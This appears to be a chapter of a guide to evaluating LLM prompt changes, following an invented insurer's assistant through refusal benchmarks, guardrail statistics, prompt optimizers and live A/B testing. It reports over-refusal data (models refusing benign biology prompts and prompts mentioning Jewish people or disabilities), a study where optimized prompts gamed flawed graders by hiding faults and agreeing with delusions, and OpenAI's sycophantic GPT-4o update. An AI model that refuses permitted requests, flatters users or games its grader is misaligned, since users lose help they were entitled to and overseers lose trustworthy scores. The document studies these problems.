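XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model can't get a good overall result by answering everything.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones. It contains about 80,000 harmless prompts and 600 toxic ones. About 1,000 of the harmless prompts form a hard subset, chosen because at least three leading models had refused them. Random everyday requests would have produced very few refusals, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that selecting prompts this way exaggerates refusal rates.

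Newer tests cover situations these miss. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and a companion test that uses multi-turn conversations. FalseReject's labels distinguish safe partial answers from direct refusals.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes the classic refusal tests as close to saturated for the six recent models it tests. Developers' own tests also show low refusal rates. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. A 500-request test would be too small to distinguish these rates.

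Refusal rates can be much higher in specialized fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of attempts at benign biology research prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. The test used only 12 of these prompts, each repeated five times, and the published intervals treat all 60 attempts as independent, so they understate the uncertainty about other biology questions. The results still show that a model with a low general refusal rate can refuse many benign prompts in one field.

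The insurer needs its own borderline requests, because public tests contain few questions about claims. For example, a policyholder who asks "My ex-husband set fire to the shed. Am I covered?" mentions a crime but needs an answer. The team should keep such requests separate from the 500 logged ones, which it uses to estimate the refusal rate in ordinary use.

### How safety prompts change both rates

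Röttger and colleagues added a safety prompt to the open model Mistral 7B. The prompt raised full refusals of unsafe requests from 23.5% to 87.5%, but it also raised full refusals of safe ones from 0.8% to 9.6%.

The size of this trade-off depends on the model. Cui and colleagues gave four models a prompt that told them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals rose by about 35 points on toxic requests and 55 on harmless ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 20 points on toxic requests and 10 on harmless ones.

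Newer models show similar trade-offs. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity coding tests, but also had a higher rate of needless refusal. The company accepts that its safeguards around Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests.

When refusals of harmful requests increase, the model may have become better at recognizing them, or it may just refuse more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the two effects separately:

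discriminability = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. Higher discriminability means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower criterion means it refuses more readily.

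Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. The average criterion fell from 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering to 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusing, and it fell for every model. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on discriminability. More explicit instructions also made the models refuse more readily but did not reliably improve discriminability.

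For a model with a discriminability of 2.4, that change in criterion would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 82% for harmful requests and from 4% to 7% for harmless ones. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each.

The insurer can use the same calculation if it adds requests that the assistant should refuse, such as help with faking a burglary. Suppose the assistant refuses 80% of these with the old prompt. If the new prompt only makes it readier to refuse, its refusal rate should rise to about 91% on harmful requests when it rises from 2% to 6% on harmless ones. A result well above 91% would suggest that the new prompt also makes the assistant better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

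A model that refuses more requests isn't necessarily safer. Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' refusal rates on toxic and harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between needless refusals and harmful replies in their 21 models. The studies tested different models, and the first counted refusals of toxic requests while the second counted harmful replies. These measures differ because a model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B needlessly refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave harmful replies to 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata 7B needlessly refused 40.7% of harmless requests and gave harmful replies to 11.7% of toxic ones.

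### Side effects of detoxification

Developers have also tried to make models less toxic by removing text that classifiers flagged as toxic from their training data. Hartmann and colleagues cite research from 2021 showing that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people, because the classifiers flagged it too often. The resulting models were worse at understanding and producing such language. Testing them with the same classifier couldn't reveal this, because it measured only whether their output looked toxic.

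Models can also refuse benign prompts more often when the prompts mention certain groups. In Al Hasan and Biswas's more recent tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. These were small open models, so the rates may not apply to the insurer's assistant.

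Frequent refusals also didn't prevent harmful replies about every group. Airavata 7B gave harmful replies to 9% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the study. An overall toxicity score would not have shown this difference between groups.

The insurer can check for needless refusals of this kind by adding a harmless personal detail to some of its requests. For example, it could ask whether the policy covers storm damage to a ramp, then ask the same question about "the ramp I use for my wheelchair". If the team repeats both versions and the assistant consistently refuses only the second, the reference to disability is probably causing the refusal.

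## Deciding when the metrics disagree

The insurer's new prompt gets more questions right than the old one, but it escalates fewer complaints from women and refuses more harmless requests. The team needs a rule for turning these mixed results into one decision. It could combine the metrics into a weighted score, look for versions that no other version beats on every metric, or require a gain on the target metric and limit the losses on the rest.

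### Weighted scores

Suppose the team gives accuracy a weight of 70% and fairness a weight of 30%, and scores fairness as 100 minus the gap between men's and women's escalation rates. (The weights are invented, like all the insurer's figures.)

- Old prompt: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 99.5 = 85.85
- New prompt: 0.7 × 82.5 + 0.3 × 94.5 = 86.10

The new prompt scores higher overall, although the gap grew from 0.5 points to 5.5. With these weights, each extra point of accuracy makes up for about 2.3 points of unfairness (0.7/0.3), so the accuracy gain could have offset an even larger gap. But the women whose serious complaints now stay with junior handlers don't benefit when other people get more accurate answers.

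The scale matters as much as the weights. Suppose the team instead scores each metric from 0 to 100 across the range it considers realistic. Accuracy of 50% scores 0 and accuracy of 100% scores 100, while a 10-point gap scores 0 and no gap scores 100. The old prompt now gets 60 for accuracy and 95 for fairness, and the new one gets 65 and 45. With the same weights, the old prompt wins by 70.5 to 59.

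Teams have a good reason to rescale metrics before averaging them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that leading models score between 0.5 and 0.8 on one benchmark and close to 0.95 on another, so an average of raw scores mixes up difficulty, scale and spread. But rescaling can make the winner depend on which other versions are tested. One common method gives the worst version tested a 0 on each metric and the best a 1. With only two prompts, the new one scores 0.7 overall and the old one 0.3. If the team adds a third draft, too poor to release, with 70% accuracy and a gap of 5.5 points, the old prompt's accuracy score becomes (80 − 70)/(82.5 − 70) = 0.8. Its total rises to 0.86 while the new prompt's stays at 0.7, so the old prompt now wins.

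Voting avoids the problem of scales. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats metrics as voters that rank the versions, and shows that majority voting gives a consistent ranking under certain conditions. One such condition is that the versions can be placed on a line, say from cautious to direct, so that each metric gets steadily worse on either side of its best point. Without such conditions, majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Voting also ignores the size of each difference. The six metrics in the insurer's plan would tie, three against three.

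### When weighting works

Every release decision trades some qualities against others, and weighting the metrics makes the trade explicit. Margins are cruder, because with a margin of 2 points, a loss of 1.9 has no effect on the decision while a loss of 2.1 blocks the release.

Weighting is easiest to justify when the metrics can be converted into one unit. If a wrong answer costs the insurer $40 to fix and a needless refusal costs $5 for a phone call, then per 10,000 questions the new prompt saves $10,000 on wrong answers (250 × $40) and adds $2,000 in phone calls (400 × $5). This assumes that the accuracy score doesn't already count the refusals. On those two metrics alone, the insurer should switch. But it can't sensibly put a price on taking women's complaints less seriously, which may also be illegal.

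Weights also matter less if changing them hardly changes the result. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models by the plain average of nine metrics, then dropped each metric in turn. The agreement between the old and new rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, never fell below 0.974 out of 1, which means at most one pair of models swapped places each time. The insurer's result depends more on the weights. The new prompt wins on raw scores only if accuracy gets more than two thirds of the weight (2.5w = 5(1 − w) gives w = 2/3), and the team gave it only slightly more, 70%.

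A combined metric is also hard to design. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how the streaming company Spotify decides on product changes. They warn that designing a good combined metric takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that people may struggle to interpret the metric.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting eight dimensions separately. Anyone who needs a summary score should declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use. Some failures also override the normal scores, as they do under IMDA's hard gates. For example, an agent with an unsafe-action rate of 20% or more gets 0 out of 4 for safety. That limit would be far too lenient for most products. The framework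 also still needs testing in real deployments.

### The Pareto front

One version dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of versions that no other version dominates. A team can discard every version outside the front without deciding how to weight the metrics.

When there are many metrics, the Pareto front rarely narrows the choice to one version. Neither of the insurer's prompts dominates the other, so both are on the front. If each of six metrics were equally likely to favor either version, independently of the others, one version would win on all six only about 3% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁶). A poor version can also stay on the front by chance, because a lead of even 0.1 points on one metric is enough to keep it there.

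The front is more useful for finding compromises that a weighted score misses. Suppose a third prompt has 80.5% accuracy and a gap of 2 points. It is on the front because it is more accurate than the old prompt and fairer than the new one. But no weighting of the raw scores would rank it first, because the old prompt scores higher whenever accuracy has less than 75% of the weight, and the new prompt scores higher whenever accuracy has more than about 64%.

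*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in automatic searches for prompts that were both accurate and short. Searches that used a fixed weighted score ended up in a narrow part of the Pareto front. The paper's method kept a range of prompts, from accurate to short, so that people could see the available trade-offs before choosing one.

### Guardrails and non-inferiority

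Under a guardrail rule, a gain on one metric can't pay for a loss on another. Spotify's version gives metrics four roles:

- Success metrics should improve, such as the minutes of music people play.
- Guardrail metrics must not fall by more than a margin. Podcast minutes might be one, in case the extra music replaces podcasts.
- Deterioration metrics must not get significantly worse. All success and guardrail metrics are in this group too.
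- Quality metrics check that the experiment itself worked.

The guardrails need a non-inferiority test, which passes only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. Finding no significant drop isn't enough. Suppose that, on 100 items, a new prompt gets 6 wrong that the old one got right and 3 right that the old one got wrong. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.51, so the drop of 3 points isn't significant. But the standard error is √((0.09 − 0.03²)/100), or about 3 points, and the paired 95% interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 2.8, so 100 items are too few to rule out a loss of nearly 9 points.

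A version can score higher than its baseline and still fail. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) allowed a loss of up to 1 point in accuracy. One prompt gained 1.7 points but failed because its interval extended to a loss of 1.3 points.

Setting the margin at zero doesn't work either. Han and Kim tried a filter that rejected any prompt with any net loss on a requirement. In three runs, the filter rejected the original prompt on a retest because the results on one or two items had changed by chance.

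The team can plan a non-inferiority test with the usual sample-size formula, using the margin in place of the difference. If 9% of items are discordant and the two versions are truly equal, the team needs 7.84 × 0.09/0.02², or about 1,760 items, for an 80% chance of passing the test with a 2-point margin.

### Testing many metrics at once

Suppose a team tests ten metrics, the new prompt changes none of them, and each test has a 5% chance of a false win. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team that releases whenever any metric improves will release many useless changes. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten metrics would need a p-value below 0.005. The insurer doesn't need this correction for accuracy, because it chose a single target metric in advance.

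Guardrails don't need a correction for multiple comparisons either, if a change must pass all of them. A prompt whose fairness loss exceeds the margin can be released only if it wrongly passes the fairness test, which happens at most 2.5% of the time with a 95% interval. Adding more guardrails can only lower that chance.

Requiring a version to pass every guardrail makes good versions fail more often. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Schultzberg and colleagues therefore correct the power of the tests instead of the significance level. If each guardrail has a 4% chance of wrongly failing, the chance that at least one of the five wrongly fails is at most 20%, whether or not they are independent. Each test then needs about 76% more items than it would at 80% power.

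Combining several tasks into one test can also hide a loss on one of them. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that lost 0.11 points over six benchmarks, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. They also compared the largest standardized drop on any one benchmark with the largest drops in simulations where each changed answer became right or wrong at random, which gave a p-value of 0.014. Pooling is better at finding a small loss spread over every task, while testing the largest drop is better when the loss is mostly on one task.

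### The insurer's scorecard

Before the test, the team set a margin of 2 points each for the fairness gap, refusals of harmless requests, and worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions the application answers correctly in all five wordings.

| Metric | Old prompt | New prompt | Change and 95% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (target) | 80.0% | 82.5% | 2.5 points better (0.5 to 4.5) | Must improve | Pass |
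| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 better | Any | Pass |
| Worst-case accuracy | 70% | 66% | 4 points worse (1.7 to 6.3) | 2 points | Fail |
| Fairness gap | 0.5 points | 5.5 points | 5 points worse (1.5 to 8.5) | 2 points | Fail |
| Toxic replies | 3 in 2,000 | 0 in 2,000 | An increase of up to about 0.15 points is possible | Depends on the margin | Unclear |
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 6% | 4 points worse (1.5 to 6.5) | 2 points | Fail |

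The team should not release the new prompt. Accuracy improved, but the intervals for three guardrails extend well beyond their margins.

Because these tests were small, failing a guardrail is weak evidence of harm. If a new prompt were exactly as good as the old one on these three metrics, with the same rates of flips and refusals, and changed as many worst-case results as this one did, it would pass the three guardrails about 39%, 37% and 61% of the time. It would pass all three only about 9% of the time. To give such a prompt an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, the insurer would need about 2,740 questions instead of 1,000, 1,180 pairs of complaints instead of 400, and 780 harmless requests instead of 500.

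The verdict is still sound, because all three intervals also exclude zero. The p-values are about 0.001 for worst-case accuracy, 0.005 for fairness and 0.002 for refusals. Each is below 0.0083, the Bonferroni threshold for six metrics, so the new prompt almost certainly made all three worse. The team can be less sure that each loss exceeds 2 points, since the intervals start at 1.5 to 1.7. But under a non-inferiority rule, the team can accept the new version only if it can show that each loss is smaller than 2 points.

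The pass on calibration also deserves little weight, because the error rate among the most confident half of the answers rose from 5% to 17.5%. The team thought of checking this only after seeing the results, so it can't count as a guardrail set in advance, but it supports the same decision.

### Goodhart's law

The team will now revise and retest the prompt, perhaps many times. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

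One statistical reason is that drafts can get different scores both because some give better answers and because some happen to suit the scorer, for example by writing longer replies. If these two causes are unrelated, roughly normally distributed and contribute equally to the variation in scores, a draft that scores 6 points above average is on average only 3 points better. A new held-out set won't correct this, because the draft will still suit the same scorer.

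A draft can also improve its score by getting worse at something. The insurer's new prompt achieved a perfect calibration error by giving every answer the same confidence, so its confidence couldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Automatic prompt optimizers

Software that rewrites prompts to raise a score makes this more likely, because it tries many changes without checking whether they make sense. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such optimizer. GEPA runs a prompt on a few training items and gives the transcripts and scores to a language model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision scores higher on the same items, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool of candidate prompts. On six tasks, GEPA beat a reinforcement learning method by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs.

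GEPA (short for "Genetic-Pareto") keeps prompts that do best on at least one validation item, so that it has varied prompts to build on, and finally returns the one with the highest average score. Its Pareto front compares prompts across validation items, not across qualities such as accuracy and fairness. If the score measures only accuracy, the returned prompt may be worse on the other qualities.

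In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave the prompt optimizer GEPA deliberately flawed scoring rules. In one task, a small open model had to solve a word puzzle and list possible faults in its own answer. The grader read those comments, so admitting a fault could lower the score. In another task, responses scored higher for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user was inclined to trust AI. Optimization generally raised the flawed score and lowered the score for what the researchers wanted.

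The optimized prompts often described the trick in plain English. When another model removed those instructions, the bad behavior became less common and the true score rose. This is encouraging for teams that read their prompts, but the researchers made the tricks easier to find and remove by telling the optimizer to look for them and telling the editing model which one to delete. In rare cases, a prompt caused the behavior without describing it.

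Han and Kim ran GEPA and two other prompt optimizers on questions that require facts from several passages. The original prompt asked for a JSON object with an answer and citations, but the optimizers' score counted only correct answers. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the share of replies that broke the citation rule also rose, by 11 to 42 points. Reading the optimized prompts would not have helped much in spotting this problem, because the key phrase of each requirement was still there in 61 of 63 cases.

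The cause was the length limit. The new prompts made the model reason in writing before it gave the JSON, and 14–47% of replies reached the 200-token limit before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the citation losses disappeared and accuracy rose further. The replies still broke the instruction to output only JSON, which would be a problem for software that can't skip the extra text. When a guardrail fails, a team should therefore look for a simple technical cause before it abandons the prompt.

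Some optimized prompts involve no visible trade-off. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a prompt optimized with GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on math problems from 85.2% to 90.8% (p = 0.0047) and cut the average response time by 30%. This result comes from a single optimization run, and neither metric measures fairness or refusals.

Newer optimizers search for prompts that meet several goals at once. *MAGE* (2026) replaces the single score with three, including accuracy and prompt length, and drops a prompt only if another is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. With three candidates per round, the candidates' accuracy differed too little for this to help, but it became useful with five. The insurer could give such an optimizer its guardrail metrics, but it would then need other tests for the final decision.

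### Step-by-step prompting and bias

A popular technique can also improve one quality while damaging another. In 2022, asking a model to "think step by step" was a well-known way to improve its reasoning. *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested it on three GPT-3 models with questions designed to reveal stereotypes, such as which of two people had more than one wife. The right answer was always that the question gave too little information. Step-by-step prompting lowered the share of right answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points.

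They also asked 200 harmful questions. The share of replies that discouraged the harm fell by 19.4 points on average, almost entirely because the newest model's share fell from 78% to 25%. The other two models' shares fell by 1 and 4 points. The newest model did slightly better on the stereotype questions, so the effect was already mixed in 2022.

Later results on whether reasoning reduces bias are still mixed. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on gender stereotypes. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3 8B's share of right answers from 43% to 76% on one benchmark, but lowered Qwen 2.5 32B's from 78% to 69% on another. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found that reasoning reduced the average rate of biased code from 64% to 40%.

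The choice of fairness metric may explain some of the disagreement. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three open models that predicted people's income, reoffending or missed credit payments. Across 41,404 pairs of profiles that differed only in race or sex, reasoning raised the share of pairs with different predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%, removing 620 such differences but creating 3,508. However, the gap between groups grew in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one.

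Pan and colleagues interpret the flips as bias that reasoning creates. But the group gaps didn't move consistently, so some of the flips may instead be instability. Any small change to the input can change the course of a long chain of reasoning. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that switching reasoning off made models perform worse, so that isn't an easy fix. A team that adds or removes step-by-step reasoning should rerun its fairness tests as well as its accuracy test.

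### The ChatGPT sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had passed most of its checks. It released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

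OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, whose weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in check. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't report an experiment that separated the changes' effects.

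Before the release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good results. It released the model because of those results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

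The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so a model that flattered people could do well at both stages. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or testers' judgment. It also planned to let some users test certain models early and give direct feedback. The insurer should be similarly careful with ratings, because a policyholder who is wrongly told that her claim is covered will probably click thumbs-up.

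## Testing on live users and after release

Suppose the insurer's team revises the new prompt until it passes every guardrail on fresh test items while keeping its 82.5% accuracy. (The insurer's figures are still invented.) The team still can't tell from offline tests whether policyholders would understand a reply, act on it or ask something unexpected next, because no policyholder receives the replies. The tests also cover only inputs that somebody logged or thought of.

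*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) shows that a model can answer the same question differently in a user's logged-in session than in the isolated requests of an ordinary offline test. If the insurer's assistant remembers earlier chats, some policyholders will get answers that the team never tested.

### Shadow tests and canary releases

A staged release shows the new version to nobody at first, then to a few people, then to more. In a shadow test, the application sends a copy of each live message to the new version and saves the reply without showing it to anyone. Both versions answer the same messages, so the team can compare their replies in pairs on current traffic. The software must stop the new version from taking any action, such as moving a complaint to another queue. A shadow test can't show how people react to the new version, because policyholders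 see and respond only to the old version's replies.

The next stage is a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes one that sends about 10% of live traffic to the new version, scores both versions the same way, and automatically returns to the old version if the metrics get worse. A canary release catches common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 500 policyholders use the new version, a fault that affects 1% of policyholders will almost certainly appear, but one that affects 0.1% has only a 39% chance of appearing.

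### Designing the randomized test

If the canary release goes well, the team can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to the two versions and compares their outcomes. The groups are alike on average, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the version.

The team should assign each policyholder to one version of the application. If it assigned each message separately, one person could get answers from both versions in the same conversation, and nobody could tell which version led to her complaint a week later. Code can choose the group from the customer number, so that each policyholder gets the same version on every visit. The team should also count people rather than messages in the analysis, because one person's messages aren't independent.

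The main outcome should measure whether the assistant helped. Thumbs-up ratings mostly measure approval, and they misled OpenAI before it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. *From Metrics to Meaning* describes a production chatbot in which fewer than 5% of replies get any rating. People with strong reactions may also be more likely to give one.

Heavier use doesn't prove that users benefit, either. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot. People whose version had the full set of LLM features used it on significantly more days than people with the basic version, but changes in mood scores did not differ significantly between the two groups.

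The insurer could measure the share of users who complain within 30 days. But complaints could also fall because the new version discourages them, so claims handlers should grade a random sample of answers from both groups as well.

Before looking at the outcome, the team should check that the groups are the planned sizes. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* reports that about 6% of the company's tests fail this check. In one test on its MSN site, showing more items in an image carousel increased engagement, but the initial results showed a decrease. Some people had used the new carousel so much that software mistook them for bots and removed them from the data.

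The check is a chi-square test, and Microsoft investigates if the p-value is below 0.0005. Suppose the insurer plans equal groups but gets 79,200 and 77,600 people, a split of 50.5% to 49.5%. The difference looks small, but the p-value is about 0.00005, so something has probably gone wrong. The same percentages among 1,000 people would be unremarkable.

### How many users the test needs

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula for the number of users in each of two equal groups, with 80% power and a 5% significance level:

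n = 16 × variance / difference²

If 2.0% of users complain, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. To detect a fall to 1.8%, the insurer needs 16 × 0.0196 / 0.002², or about 78,000 users in each group. If 10,000 new people use the assistant each week, the test will take almost 16 weeks. Keeping the new version at 10% of users would raise the total number of users needed from about 157,000 to about 436,000.

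The paired offline test needed about 1,310 questions to detect its 2.5-point gain. The live test needs far more people because the difference is only 0.2 points and each person sees one version, so the results can't be paired. A larger effect on complaints is unlikely because the new prompt reduces wrong answers by an eighth, from 20% to 17.5%. Even if every complaint came from a wrong answer, complaints would fall only to about 1.75%.

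Small live tests also produce many false wins, because most changes don't help. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates for tested changes, which range from 8% at Airbnb's search team to 33% at Microsoft. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are real improvements. Tests with 80% power find 80 of them, but about 22 of the 900 useless changes also produce significant wins, so 22% of the wins are false. Tests with 20% power find only 20 of the real improvements and produce the same 22 or so false wins, so more than half of the wins are false.

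### Checking the results early

If people check a 16-week test as it runs and stop as soon as an ordinary p-value falls below 5%, they will get too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a p-value that low. When the versions are equally good, five evenly spaced checks give a false alarm about 14% of the time, and 20 checks about 25%.

Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, examined 2,089 real A/B tests on Adobe's platform. Ordinary significance tests with repeated checks found 901 significant results, but 308 of those weren't significant under a method that accounts for the repeated checks. Some of the 308 may be real effects, since the stricter method has less power.

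Sequential tests let a team stop early without raising the overall false alarm rate. There are two main kinds:

- **A group sequential test** fixes the schedule of checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one. With five checks, the insurer could stop whenever the p-value fell below about 1.6%, and the overall false alarm rate would stay at 5%.
- **An anytime-valid test** allows checks at any moment. Its interval has to hold at every moment, so it is wider. By the formula that Maharaj and colleagues use, the margin is at least about 3 standard errors, instead of 1.96. The test needs two to three times as many users for the same power as a fixed test of the right size.

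The insurer knows roughly how many users it will have, so a few scheduled checks suit its main outcome. An anytime-valid test is better for guardrails such as abusive replies, because staff may need to stop the test on any day. If the team stops early because the change looks better, the true gain is probably smaller than the measured one.

### Nubank's live experiment

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank A/B tested a customer support agent that answers customers who ask where their new card is. The team compared ten variants with an older system, starting each at 1% of traffic and then increasing its share.

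The main outcomes were a satisfaction score, collected from customers right after the conversation, and self-service, the share of customers who got help without a member of staff. Satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points but was still 10 points below the score for Nubank's expert staff. Self-service rose by 29 points. Four other agents gained between 4.5 and 40 points in satisfaction.

A company can raise satisfaction by passing its hardest cases to people, as Gupta and colleagues point out, but self-service rose too, so this probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger problem is that the old system could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer, while later variants could track deliveries and order replacement cards. The gain therefore can't be credited to better prompts alone. The paper also doesn't give the number of customers or confidence intervals. A score collected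 minutes after a conversation can't reflect a wrong answer that the customer discovers a week later.

### How well offline scores predict live results

In Nubank's tests, the variants that improved most offline also had the largest gains in customer satisfaction. Two variants that reduced offline failures by 20 to 25 points had a 37-point gain in satisfaction, while one that barely improved offline had almost no gain. These results are encouraging, but they cover about ten versions of one agent, and the team had already used the offline scores to drop weak variants.

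Meta gives more detailed evidence in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and ran it on replies to a fixed set of 4,832 cases. Their formula combined the classifier's score with other information, including whether the new version's model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier. Once the formula was final, they compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later live experiments.

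| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| Models from different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models from the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

F1 here reflects both missed live effects and falsely predicted ones. The classifier alone predicted the wrong direction 31 times and the combined score never did, but that improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers. A prompt edit keeps the same model, so the last row is the relevant one for the insurer. In that row's 78 comparisons, the combined score predicted an effect 42 times, and 25 of those predictions matched a significant live result. It missed eight other live effects.

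The combined score reached 72% on a different set of comparisons, where five other evaluators in use at Meta scored between 0% and 47%. All these scores predict engagement rather than benefit, so a policyholder who came back within six hours because the first answer was wrong would count as a success.

A model judge's high success rate in predicting A/B test results can also be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the changed version wins most of the tests in published collections. A judge that always prefers the changed version can therefore look 75–85% accurate even though its predictions are useless.

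Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, explains why a judge's agreement with people isn't enough to justify skipping the live test. A team needs evidence from many similar past changes that differences in the offline score predicted differences in the live outcome. In 183 headline tests, a judge's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The judge rated how clearly a headline described the article, so its weak relationship with clicks isn't surprising, but many teams also use offline scores that measure something other than the outcome they care about.

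Even when offline effects predict live effects well, a team can skip the live test for only some changes. In Schultzberg's example, the offline effects explain 60% of the variation in live effects. If the team accepts a 10% risk of a wrong decision, it can release 14% of changes and reject 6% without a live test, but must test the other 80% live. The example assumes 200 past changes, far more than the insurer has. The insurer should use offline tests to discard bad versions and test the rest live.

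A company that starts releasing some changes based on offline scores alone should still A/B test a random few of them. Otherwise, it will have no live results to check whether the scores still predict how changes perform with users.

### Auditing answers that have no labels

After release, somebody has to check live answers to know which are right. Checking only flagged answers, such as those with low confidence or a thumbs-down, finds faults efficiently but gives a badly distorted error rate. The team can correct this by also auditing a random sample of the rest and weighting each audited answer by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

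Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers in a week and the software flags 500.

| Answers | Total | Audited | Wrong in audit | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 120 | 2.5 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 200 | 30 | 47.5 | 1,425 |

The estimated error rate is 1,725/10,000, or about 17%. Without weights it would be 37.5%. More than four fifths of the errors are among answers that nobody flagged. The margin of error is about 5 points, so one week's audit can detect only a large drop in accuracy. Combining four weeks of audits would halve the margin.

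The team can use the same sample to measure calibration if it applies the weights when calculating the share of correct answers at each stated confidence level. The sample should include answers that the software withheld.

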